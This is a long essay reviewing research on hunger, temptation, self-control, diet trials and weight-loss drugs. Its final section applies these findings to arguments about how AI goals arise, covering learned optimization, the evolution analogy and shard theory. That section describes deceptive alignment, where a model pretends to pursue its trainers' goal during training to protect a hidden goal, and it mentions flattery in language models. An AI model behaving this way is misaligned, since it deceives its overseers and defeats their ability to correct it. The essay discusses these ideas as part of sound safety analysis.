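An experiment in which mice worked for their food provides better evidence that relief matters. Eleven well-fed mice had already learned to press a lever for food pellets, and when the light stimulation first came on, they pressed about as much as hungry mice. But the light stayed on no matter how much they ate. Over fifteen sessions, their pressing fell nearly to the level of mice without stimulation, although they still ate as much as before when food was free. The pellets probably stopped being worth the work because they never ended the hunger.

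### Hunger neurons at the sight of food

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded the activity of AgRP neurons instead of controlling it. In mice that had fasted overnight, activity began to fall the moment a pellet of ordinary chow arrived. The researchers had expected it to fall gradually as the mice ate. After five minutes the signal was down by 37%, and 96% of the change had happened before the first bite.

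A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in fasted mice, and by 24% even in mice that had been eating freely and did not respond to chow. When the mice could smell the peanut butter but not see or reach it, the signal dipped slightly and recovered within eight minutes. When the researchers took food away after two minutes, the signal recovered, but roughly ten times more slowly than it had fallen.

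Betley and colleagues found the same drop in individual cells. In four hungry mice, 106 of 110 AgRP neurons became less active when the mice got chow. A fake pellet, such as a block of wood, also reduced activity, but only until the mouse touched it. After training, a brief light and sound that came before food reduced activity too, so some of the response depends on learning. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* adds recordings of the cells' electrical firing, which rose slowly over the day and fell quickly with feeding.

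It is puzzling that the neurons that can make a full mouse eat are nearly quiet by the time a hungry mouse starts eating. Chen and colleagues suggested that mice learn from experience that finding food relieves hunger only briefly unless they also eat it. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, gives a different explanation. It reports that stimulating the neurons before food was available still made mice eat intensely once the food arrived. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes this to neuropeptide Y, which the neurons release and whose effects outlast their firing.

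The first of these two later papers also found that stimulation made mice prefer the foods paired with it, which is hard to reconcile with Betley's flavour experiment. Both results could be right if hunger is mildly unpleasant when there is no food and makes food more rewarding when it is available. That would leave Berridge's view mostly intact and give relief a smaller role than the old theory did.

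If the dieter's hunger neurons work like a mouse's, seeing the cake may quiet them just when she wants it most. Her temptation at midnight would then not directly reflect how active those neurons are. The smell of food may even help her a little, since *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes a pathway through which it produces satiety before a meal. Shefrin and Thaler's restaurant customer orders too much when he smells the kitchen, which fits poorly with this finding, but he is an economist's illustration rather than experimental evidence.

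### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge taught twelve rats to avoid a metal lever. Each time the lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a tube delivered a solution with about three times the sodium chloride concentration of seawater into the rat's mouth, and the rat gaped in disgust. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which the rats liked, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats reliably turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

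The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day the researchers presented the salt lever again, without any salt. Within seconds the rats were sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had only ever found the solution disgusting. The sugar lever was about as attractive as before, and the rats still ignored the third lever.

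Later that day the rats tasted the solution again and showed forty times as many signs of liking it as on any previous day. But this did not make the lever more attractive than it had already become. Once the rats had recovered their sodium, the lever lost much of its appeal, again before they had tasted the solution in their new condition.

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, an agent stores a value for each cue, based on what has followed it in the past. The salt lever's stored value should have been strongly negative, and nothing had happened since to raise it. The rats therefore cannot have relied on a stored value alone. They must have remembered that the lever went with saltiness, and their brains must have evaluated saltiness afresh for a body short of sodium. This means a change in bodily state can change the value of a learned cue without new learning. Byrnes draws on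 this experiment for his model of the brain's two subsystems.

Robinson and Berridge express the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. If we leave out rewards expected further in the future, a cue's present pull is

r + log κ

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ represents its current state. In the state where the animal did its learning, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. Suppose the lever's learned value is −2. With natural logarithms, the lever becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 7.4. Multiplying r by κ would not work, because a negative number stays negative however much a positive factor enlarges it.

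The formula shows how a cue can go from repellent to attractive, but it does not explain how the brain selects the right cue. If a single κ applied to everything, the third lever, whose learned value was about zero, would have become attractive too. It did not, so κ must be specific to things associated with salt.

This result may not generalise far. In some earlier studies, rats that had learned an action for obtaining salt did not perform it when they became short of sodium until they had tasted salt again in that state. Robinson and Berridge think their rats behaved differently because a distinctive cue, the lever, was in front of them. The shortage made the lever attractive to their rats, while the earlier rats did not work out that an action they knew had become useful.

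Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that tasting salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, which are important for reward, but increased it when the rats were short of sodium. The paper describes salt as the only food known to its researchers that can either punish or reward an animal, depending on its bodily state. Hunger, by contrast, makes cake more appealing to people who mostly liked it already.

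The experiment is still a useful warning for anyone inferring an AI's goals from its behaviour in training. Someone who had watched the rats avoid the lever fifty times would have wrongly predicted that they would avoid it again on the day of the test. But the rats' behaviour changed because they had inherited an appetite for sodium that they had never needed before. A trained model would surprise its developers in the same way only if it had some comparable internal state that could change what it pursued.

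The rats also had no way of knowing beforehand that they would come to want the lever, whereas the dieter has been hungry before.

### Dieters and smokers in the scanner

None of these animals was trying to resist anything. Most experiments on resisting temptation use people, who can follow instructions and report what they want. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned the brains of 37 people who said they were dieting. The participants rated fifty foods for taste, then for health. The researchers picked a food that each person had rated neutral on both and asked them to choose between it and each of the others. To make the choices real, participants had to eat what they had chosen on one randomly selected trial.

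Hare and colleagues classified 19 participants as self-controllers and 18 as non-self-controllers, based on whether they turned down foods they found tasty but unhealthy. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, tracked how much the person wanted a food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher and further to the side, was more active when people exercised self-control, and its activity was related to activity in the ventromedial area.

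From this, the researchers proposed that the dorsolateral area changes the value signal to take health into account, and that the person then chooses the food with the higher value. If they are right, Sripada's dieter Sally acts on her strongest desire when she refuses the pie, because thinking about her health has made the pie less desirable to her.

In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the study using an analysis plan they had published in advance. They again found that the value signal reflected both taste and health in self-controllers but only taste in the others. However, they did not find strong support for the theory that the dorsolateral area controls this signal.

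Scans alone could not have settled that question, because two areas can be active together without one controlling the other. Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010), in *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. When they disrupted the left side, people more often chose a smaller sum immediately over a larger sum later. But the pulses did not change how attractive people rated the two sums.

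This area seems to matter for self-control, but perhaps not by changing what people value. Figner's result fits Sripada's theory better than Hare's, since it suggests that something besides valuation helps determine the choice. But his experiment involved money rather than food, and ratings may be too crude to detect a small change in value, so neither theory has a clear advantage yet.

Telling people what to think about tests more directly whether thinking weakens a desire. In *Prefrontal–striatal pathway underlies cognitive regulation of craving*, Kober, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2010) showed 21 cigarette smokers pictures of cigarettes and food. On some trials they told the smokers to think about how it would feel to have the item now, and on others about the long-term consequences of having it regularly. The smokers reported less craving when they thought about the consequences.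 Activity also fell in the ventral striatum, an area that earlier work had linked to craving, and rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex.

Because the experimenters decided what each person would think about on each trial, differences in self-control between people cannot easily explain the difference in reported craving. The smokers may have partly reported what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. The brain activity makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, since people cannot easily produce such activity to please someone. But each trial lasted only seconds, and a smoker who feels less craving for a pictured cigarette may still be unable to give up smoking.

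The instructions also prompted the smokers to think of the consequences, whereas a dieter has to do so without a prompt and care enough about the consequences to keep thinking about them. Kober's result is compatible with Hume's view, provided that the smokers already cared about the consequences. The experiment therefore shows that directing one's thoughts can work as a technique, but not that reasoning can supply the motive for using it.

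### Waiting for marshmallows

Young children can resist a temptation better when they cannot see it. In *Attention in delay of gratification*, Mischel and Ebbesen (1970) offered nursery-school children a choice between a less preferred treat immediately and a better one if they waited for the experimenter to return. Children who could see both treats waited about one minute on average, compared with about eleven minutes for those who could see neither. The exact figures are unreliable because each condition had only eight children, but the difference was large. The result also supports a dieter's decision to remove cake from the house rather than rely on resisting it.

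Researchers later used the same procedure, now known as the marshmallow test, to predict how children would turn out. Shoda, Mischel and Peake (1990), in *Predicting adolescent cognitive and self-regulatory competencies from preschool delay of gratification*, found that children who had waited longer went on to score much higher on American college-entrance tests. But the finding came from only 35 children, most of them from families connected with Stanford University.

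Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) used a much larger and more varied sample in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*. They studied 918 children, focusing on the 552 whose mothers had not completed college. In this group, each extra minute a child waited at about age four and a half predicted school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age fifteen. This association was about half as large as the original one, and it shrank by two thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, early ability and the home environment. Most of the remaining difference was between children who could wait at least twenty seconds and those who could not. Waiting time had little connection with behaviour problems at fifteen.

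In *Delay of gratification and adult outcomes*, Sperber, Vandell and colleagues (2024) followed up 702 participants from the same study and found that waiting time did not reliably predict how they were doing at 26. How long a child waits for a sweet is apparently a poor measure of a lasting ability to oppose one's drives. This does not contradict Mischel and Ebbesen's experiment, which tested what makes waiting easier rather than which children will succeed.

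### Whether resisting uses up willpower

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) proposed in *Ego Depletion* that resisting one temptation might make the next harder to resist. They put hungry students in a room with fresh chocolate cookies and radishes, and allowed some to eat only the radishes. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, compared with about nineteen for those who had eaten chocolate. The researchers concluded that self-control draws on a limited resource, which resisting the cookies had partly used up.

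Many small studies seemed to confirm the effect. A 2010 review by Martin Hagger and others estimated its average size at about 0.6 standard deviations, which would make it easy to notice in ordinary life. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) then tested 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

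Supporters of the theory objected that the replication used a poor task, in which people watched for the letter "e" on a screen. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), some of whom had published earlier evidence for depletion, tried again with tasks that experts had helped to choose. Their study, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, covered 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06.

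These replications used only short tasks, so they don't rule out that refusing food all day wears people down. But they remove the main experimental reason for thinking that each refusal uses up some of the willpower needed for the next. If the dieter gives in at midnight after resisting biscuits all afternoon, the smell of the cake or her lack of dinner is a better-supported explanation than depleted willpower.

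## Diet trials, surveys and case reports

A dieter has to keep refusing food for months or years, far longer than any laboratory task lasts. In trials, people who join diet programmes usually lose weight at first and then slowly regain it. West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, reanalysed 249 randomised trials of programmes that help people eat less and exercise more. Participants had lost 5.1 kg on average by the end of a programme, then regained about 0.1 kg a month. The researchers project that, at that rate, participants would return to their starting weight after 3.9 years.

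An earlier analysis of 155 trials, *Weight regain after behavioural weight management programmes*, gives a more encouraging result because it compares participants with control groups. At the end of the programmes, participants had lost 2.8 kg more than the controls, and some of that difference remained for at least five years. Both results can be right if the controls were gaining weight, because a dieter who is back at her old weight after four years may still be lighter than she would have been without the diet.

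Some people do much better than average. According to *What Happens to Adults, From Different Socio-Economic Backgrounds, Who Join a Community Weight Management Programme?*, studies suggest that 15–25% of people lose at least a tenth of their weight and keep it off.

### Hunger after weight loss

Regaining weight may be common partly because losing it makes people hungrier. In *Long-Term Persistence of Hormonal Adaptations to Weight Loss* (2011), Priya Sumithran and colleagues put 50 overweight or obese people on a very-low-energy diet for ten weeks. The participants lost 13.5 kg on average. Their hunger increased, as did their levels of ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates appetite. Their levels of leptin, a hormone from fat cells that signals the body's energy reserves to the brain, fell. A year later they had regained some of the weight, but their hunger and several of the hormones had not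 returned to their original levels.

If this is typical, a dieter who succeeds has to oppose a stronger drive than the one she started with. Whether the hormones cause the regain is less clear. A three-year study, *Can a Higher Protein/Low Glycemic Index vs. a Conventional Diet Attenuate Changes in Appetite and Gut Hormones Following Weight Loss?*, tested the hypothesis that people with larger hormonal changes regain more weight, and found no such correlation. It suggests that the hormones may just be moving towards the levels of people who were never overweight. In *Levels of hormones regulating appetite and energy homeostasis*, people who had lost only about 5% of their weight showed little change in most of the short-term appetite hormones after a year and a half. The extra hunger after a large weight loss seems real, but researchers have not shown how much of the regain it explains.

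### Drugs that weaken the drive

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. The drug reduces hunger and makes people feel full sooner, so they have less temptation to resist. In the main trial, STEP 1, John Wilding and colleagues (2021) gave 1,961 adults weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, people on the drug had lost 14.9% of their weight on average, compared with 2.4% for people on the placebo.

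Another trial, STEP 4, tested what happens when people stop taking semaglutide. Participants all took the drug for 20 weeks and lost about a tenth of their weight. Domenica Rubino and colleagues (2021) then randomly assigned 803 of them either to continue or to switch to a placebo without being told. Over the next 48 weeks, those who continued lost a further 7.9%, while those on the placebo regained 6.9%. Both groups had instructions to eat 500 kilocalories a day less than they needed and to exercise for 150 minutes a week, but as *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* notes, this was not enough to preserve the weight loss without the drug.

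Because people were randomly assigned to stay on the appetite-suppressing drug or switch to a placebo, the two groups should have been about equally intelligent, keen to lose weight and aware of their own weaknesses. Taking the drug changed the result by almost 15 percentage points. So the strength of the drive mattered a great deal for most of these people, even though they had an explicit goal that opposed it. The comparison is imperfect because people on the placebo may have noticed their appetite returning, guessed what had happened and lost heart.

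Tirzepatide, a newer drug that imitates two gut hormones, shows the same pattern. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic Care?* reports that people in a similar trial lost 20.9% of their weight in 36 weeks. Those who then switched to a placebo regained 14%, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5%.

West and colleagues pooled 37 studies of people who had stopped taking weight-loss drugs and compared them with the diet programmes:

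| Treatment | Average loss by the end | Regain per month | Projected return to starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and exercise programmes | 5.1 kg | 0.1 kg | 3.9 years |
| All weight-loss drugs | 8.3 kg | 0.4 kg | 1.7 years |
| Semaglutide and tirzepatide | 14.7 kg | 0.8 kg | 1.5 years |

The last column is partly guesswork because only one of the drug studies followed people for more than a year after they stopped taking the drug. In an extension of STEP 1, people were still 5.6% below their starting weight a year after stopping, and the regain seemed to be slowing. *Post-cessation Weight Regain After Weight Management Medications* (2026) puts the average regain at 7.2% of body weight, but its 17 studies varied widely. Another 2026 review, *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, concludes that regain begins within months but varies between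 people.

People who lose more weight tend to regain it faster, but this does not fully explain why weight returns faster after drugs than after diets, because the difference remained among people who had lost the same amount. West and colleagues suggest that dieters learn practical ways of coping, whereas people on a drug have less need to. This is plausible, but their own results give it little support, because people who got more help with diet and exercise while taking a drug did not regain weight more slowly afterwards. Coping skills may only develop properly when people practise them while hungry. The comparison is also indirect, since drugs and diets were mostly tested in separate trials.

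These trials show the difference between resisting a drive, avoiding its triggers and altering the drive. The dieter resists her hunger by refusing the cake on the table, avoids a trigger by giving the cake away, and alters her hunger by taking semaglutide. All three are opposing actions, provided she does them because she foresees that she will overeat. But resistance may require her to refuse food several times a day, while the drug mainly requires her to remember her injection.

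Altering a drive takes persistence too. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* cites a study in which 53.6% of patients had stopped taking these drugs within a year and 72.2% within two. Some may have stopped because of cost or side effects, so these figures don't measure weak will. *Resistant and Refractory Obesity* describes the weight regain after stopping as a predictable physiological relapse rather than a failure of willpower. STEP 4 supports the claim that the regain is predictable and physiological. Whether it is also a failure of willpower depends on how much resistance we think a person can reasonably manage.

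### A week of ordinary desires

Diet trials measure weight, which is the combined result of thousands of decisions. To study individual decisions, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a device that signalled seven times a day for a week (*Everyday Temptations*, 2012). At each signal, people reported any desire they had felt in the last half hour. They said how strong it was, whether it conflicted with a personal goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

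Participants reported 7,827 desires. About 47% conflicted at least slightly with a goal, and people tried to resist 42%. They acted on 70% of the desires they did not resist and 17% of those they tried to resist. They therefore tried and failed to resist about 7% of all desires.

People rated 6% of their desires "irresistible", but they often resisted even these. The researchers estimate that people who tried to resist such desires gave in about 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the weakest desires. Resistance was much less effective when people were very drunk. They then acted on 55% of the desires they tried to resist and 66% of those they did not.

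Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, break down the same reports by type of desire. Some of their results are:

| Desire | Tried to resist | Acted on it despite resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | 44% | 22% |
| Non-alcoholic drinks | 28% | 20% |
| Sleep | 61% | 15% |
| Sex | 59% | 11% |
| Tobacco | 39% | 17% |
| Television, internet and other media | 23% | 42% |

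People gave in to media about twice as often as to food and almost four times as often as to sexual desire, so built-in drives were not the hardest to resist. But opportunity may explain much of the difference, because acting on a sexual desire often requires another person, while someone who wants to check her email usually can.

Opportunity also complicates the comparison between 70% and 17%. People weren't randomly assigned desires to resist, and they may have chosen to resist ones they were unlikely to act on anyway. Most participants were students, and all reported on their own behaviour. The reports also cover short periods. A woman who refuses cake at nine counts as having resisted, even if she eats it at midnight and no later signal prompts her to report it.

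Most diets eventually fail even though people resist most temptations, because dieting requires a much higher success rate than most people achieve. A dieter who tries to resist food five times a day and gives in 22% of the time still gives in about once a day. If she eats enough on those occasions, she can cancel out the calories she saved on the others.

In the Würzburg study, *Dieting and the self-control of eating in everyday environments*, Hofmann, Adriaanse and colleagues (2013) found that people who were more concerned with dieting did not want food more often or more strongly than others. They tried to resist more of their food desires (48%, compared with 35% for the others) but ate what they wanted about as often. They did not lose significantly more weight than the others over the next four months.

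Resisting temptation is also only a small part of everyday self-control. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* collected 41,461 reports from daily life, of which 33.9% involved a self-control conflict. People most often had trouble starting something, such as studying. Only 7.1% of the reports involved resisting a temptation, most often food.

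### People who meet fewer temptations

Before or after the week of signals, the Würzburg participants filled in a questionnaire about how much self-control they generally had. People who scored well above average tried to resist about 35% of their desires, compared with 42% for people who scored well below it. The high scorers were no more successful when they tried. Their desires were weaker, on average, and conflicted less with their goals. Outside raters, who judged only the types of desire, also considered the high scorers' desires slightly less problematic.

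Hofmann and colleagues think people with high self-control arrange their lives to meet fewer temptations. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) also found weaker conflicts among these people in four sets of daily reports from 559 participants. Those with high self-control did not act on conflicting desires significantly less often, but they acted more often on desires that caused no conflict. They were freer to enjoy themselves because their desires interfered less with their plans.

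However, Wenzel and colleagues caution that none of these studies measured whether people deliberately avoided temptation. Weaker conflicts could also result from good habits, or from caring less about immediate pleasure. For example, someone who does not like cake does not need willpower or a plan to avoid it. If weaker conflicts mainly reflect caring less about pleasure, the questionnaire is partly measuring how strong people's drives are.

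Experiments can separate these possibilities. In *A Stitch in Time* (2016), Angela Duckworth and colleagues randomly assigned students to different strategies for keeping to an academic goal. Some changed their surroundings, for instance by putting their phone out of reach, and others tried to resist temptation when it arose. A week later, those who had changed their surroundings reported more success and less temptation, and the lower temptation appeared to explain the difference in success. The students reported their own progress, and only over a week, but because they were randomly assigned, the result cannot simply reflect their existing habits or tastes.

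Resisting temptation can still help. *Self-control in daily life* found that people's various strategies worked about equally well, and that using several at once worked especially well. The dieter would probably do best to give the cake away and also have something to tell herself when she passes a bakery.

### Whether intelligence is what helps

Foreseeing temptation and planning around it takes some intelligence, so we might expect more intelligent people to be much better at it. The most direct evidence comes from studies of how steeply people discount delayed rewards. In *Delay discounting and intelligence* (2008), Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 such studies that measured intelligence and found that more intelligent people tended to discount less, with an average correlation of −0.23.

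A correlation of this size means that differences in intelligence account for about 5% of the differences in discounting. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average intelligence are more patient than average, compared with 43% of everyone else. Many very intelligent people would still be impatient.

Even this may overstate how much intelligence helps against a drive, because most discounting studies offer money, often imaginary. Someone good at arithmetic may see that waiting a month for a larger sum is a good investment and still be unable to resist eating cake. On the other hand, short tests measure both traits imperfectly, which tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is.

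Other abilities may matter more. In the Würzburg study, Hofmann and colleagues gave participants the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in green and have to respond to the ink colour. The task measures how well people can hold back an automatic response, not how well they reason. Dieters who did well on it reported losing about 0.6 kg over four months, while those who did badly reported gaining about 0.9 kg. These changes are small and the study needs repeating, but the results suggest that a dieter's success depends partly on her ability to stop herself, which she may lack even if she understands why she should stop.

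None of this shows that intelligence is unnecessary. Nearly all adults may be intelligent enough to see that they should get a cake out of the house, in which case more intelligence would add little. A weak correlation among people therefore cannot tell us how a mind far outside the human range would behave. Intelligence can also help in ways that discounting studies don't measure. Researchers developed a drug that weakens hunger, and a patient can benefit from it without being unusually clever or patient herself.

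### Starvation, hunger strikes and celibacy

The best-documented case of prolonged hunger is the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45. The physiologist Ancel Keys wanted to learn how to feed starving civilians after the war, and 36 conscientious objectors volunteered. For 24 weeks they ate roughly half their normal amount and lost about a quarter of their weight. Thirty-two finished. The men became preoccupied with food, and some collected cookbooks or chewed gum all day. When they could eat freely again, many ate enormous meals and still felt hungry.

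A group of healthy men resisted intense hunger for months, though most of them could have walked out and bought a meal. Several things helped them besides their own resolve. Keys had picked them from a larger pool of volunteers, his staff controlled their meals, and after one man broke the diet, Keys stopped letting the others go into town alone. The men also believed that their hunger would help people who were starving. The experiment shows what carefully chosen people can do with a stronger motive and closer supervision than most dieters have.

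Some hunger strikers refuse food until they die. In 1981, Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland went on hunger strike to demand treatment as political prisoners, and ten of them starved to death after 46 to 73 days. Such cases disprove the claim that people always give in to hunger eventually, but they don't show how often people can hold out. Histories rarely mention strikes that end after a few days, and even in 1981 several men survived because their families asked doctors to intervene. A long strike also may not require constant resistance to appetite, since doctors who have looked after hunger strikers often report that the feeling of hunger fades after the first few days without food. The Minnesota volunteers, who ate a little every day, may have had more hunger to resist.

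A hunger strike also cannot show that the striker has overcome all drives. The 1981 strikers joined one after another, and anyone who gave up would have done so while his friends were dying. Loyalty and pride could have kept them going as much as political principle, and Byrnes would trace all three to innate drives.

Lifelong celibacy is a different case because nobody dies of abstaining from sex. Some monks and nuns have evidently kept their vows, but taking a vow doesn't show that someone keeps it. Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former priest, estimated in *A Secret World* (1990) that about half of American Catholic priests were celibate at any given time. His figure is very rough because it relied on interviews collected over 25 years, many with people in therapy. Those who succeed may also have less sexual desire to resist. In a large British survey that Anthony Bogaert analysed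 in 2004, about 1% of people said they had never felt sexual attraction to anyone, and such people might find a celibate life easier to choose. Monasteries help others stay celibate by keeping many sexual triggers out of sight.

Anorexia nervosa is one of the deadliest psychiatric illnesses, though it may look like the most complete control over hunger. People who have it restrict their food to a degree that can kill them, and often they cannot stop. Some of their symptoms, such as constant thoughts about food, also appeared in the Minnesota volunteers, so starvation itself may cause them. Many patients keep restricting after deciding they want to recover, which goes against their own explicit goal as well as their hunger. Treatment aims to give them back some control over what they eat.

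## Arguments from human drives to AI goals

The diet trials and mouse experiments did not study machines, so any argument from human drives to AI goals needs an added premise about where an AI's goals come from. In the best-known argument, that premise is a comparison between training and evolution.

### The contraception argument

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked what happens when training, which is a search for a program that scores well, finds a program that also searches for ways to reach a goal. That program's goal may not be to score well. Their main example was the human brain. Evolution favours organisms that pass on many copies of their genes, but people rarely care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children.

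The argument has four premises:

1. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes.
2. The result was a set of drives, such as sexual desire, that used to lead to children. It was not a wish to pass on genes.
3. People who know this still use birth control.
4. Training shapes an AI by its results, much as evolution shaped people.

The conclusion is that training may give an AI substitutes for the goal its developers intended, and that the AI may keep these substitutes even after it understands the intended goal.

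The premise about knowledge matters because many people hope that a clever enough AI will see what its developers meant and do that instead. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander offers himself as a counterexample. He knows why he has a sex drive, but this doesn't make him want to reproduce instead. He admits that he wants children, but says this is because he likes them. If he cared about spreading his genes, he would also want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, and he doesn't. He thinks his liking for children is another of evolution's proxies for reproduction, perhaps a slightly more reliable one.

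Hubinger and colleagues thought that understanding could even make things worse. A system that knew what its trainers wanted might do it during training so that they would leave its real goal alone. They called this deceptive alignment. It has no parallel in the human case, because nobody can protect a goal by fooling natural selection.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses squirrels to explain why stand-ins arise. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to spread its genes would have to understand how winter, food and mating are connected. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any squirrel could understand that much, and a simple urge to hoard was enough. For similar reasons, people evolved to like sweetness rather than nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect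 training to pick up whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour, and they think the flattery of recent language models comes from an impulse of this kind.

This explanation depends on squirrels and people having had their urges before they could understand what the urges were good for. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text when its developers start rewarding it for being helpful, so it has a concept of helpfulness that the reward could strengthen. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this objection by arguing that the training data fit "do what helps" and "do what makes people say you helped" equally well, so a model could know the difference and still acquire the wrong goal. That is a serious problem, but better data would reduce it, whereas different winters could not have taught an early squirrel about genes.

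They also grant in a footnote that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against their cravings. Dieting is an example, but it only slightly weakens the argument, because dieters resist their cravings for their health or looks, not to leave more descendants.

### Whether people have defied evolution

Kaj Sotala, who writes about alignment, replied in 2023 that fitness is a measure of selection and not its target. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. Dividing new copies by old gives fitnesses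 of 45 and 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favours lightness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones became common again when the air cleared. Sotala therefore thinks we should compare people's goals with the traits that selection actually favoured, and on that comparison people have changed little. They still want to have sex, have children and look after them. Sexual desire alone was never enough, because a baby dies if nobody wants to keep it alive.

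People also had ways to limit family size before contraception. Sotala cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. If human desires have always led to small families when children were a burden, contraception is a new way of acting on those desires. Sotala cautiously concludes that an AI trained towards one steady goal might keep it more reliably than people have kept their mixture of goals.

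Much of this is sound biology, but it does not resolve the main worry. Dark moths spread because birds ate fewer of them, so survival and reproduction still explain which colour selection favoured. A drive can also stay the same while its results change, most easily when the drive leaves the means open. Blinking is a fixed response, but curiosity and compassion require people to work out what to do, and the answer can change suddenly. For most of history nobody could try to eradicate a disease. Once people understood how smallpox spread, motives thousands of years old led them to wipe it out. An AI with a similarly open-ended goal could start doing things its developers never saw in training, even though its goal had not changed.

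Sotala accepts that a drive can persist after its consequences have changed, but he rejects the stronger conclusion that an AI's behaviour would therefore end up unrecognisably far from the intended goal. Contraception is fairly good evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for the second, because how far the behaviour departs from the goal depends on what stands in for that goal and what new options the AI gets.

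Jacob Cannell (2023) goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment*. He measures success by counting copies of human genes, and finds people more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical species of great ape. The usual objection is that selection acts on a gene's share of its population, not the population's size. Cannell still has a point, because there would not be eight billion people if evolution's stand-ins had been as bad as the strong conclusion requires.

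In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that human learning and the brain's reward circuitry are better evidence than evolution of how training produces values. Evolution could adjust people's innate rewards only between generations, and each person then learned from whatever happened to her. Developers, by contrast, can choose the examples an AI learns from, decide what to reward in each case and correct mistakes during training. Byrnes also compares training with learning in one lifetime, though for a different reason.

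Changing the comparison is not necessarily reassuring. A child whose parents reward good marks may come to care about learning, but she may also come to care about the marks or about pleasing her parents. Those goals are also stand-ins, and she can acquire them within a few years.

### How people come to care about things

Pope developed his own account of human values, called shard theory, with Alex Turner. A shard is an influence on someone's decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. Her brain's reward system responds, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these experiences, she has a "friendship-shard" that makes her want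 to spend time with the friend whenever he is nearby.

The reward helped create her interest in her friend, but she cares about the friend rather than the reward. In an interview with the alignment podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said such cases are worth studying because anyone who wants to align an AI with human values should know how those values arise. Shard theory also offers hope that if crude rewards can lead people to care about friends, strangers and even animals, the right rewards might lead an AI to care about people.

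Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of their supplement, traces sympathy to a shortcut for predicting other people. Early humans needed to predict one another, and because their brains were alike, they could do it by imagining being the other person. They then felt some of the pain they imagined. An AI does not start with a human brain and has to learn about people from outside. In their comparison, someone who knew only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need blood, but it works without any.

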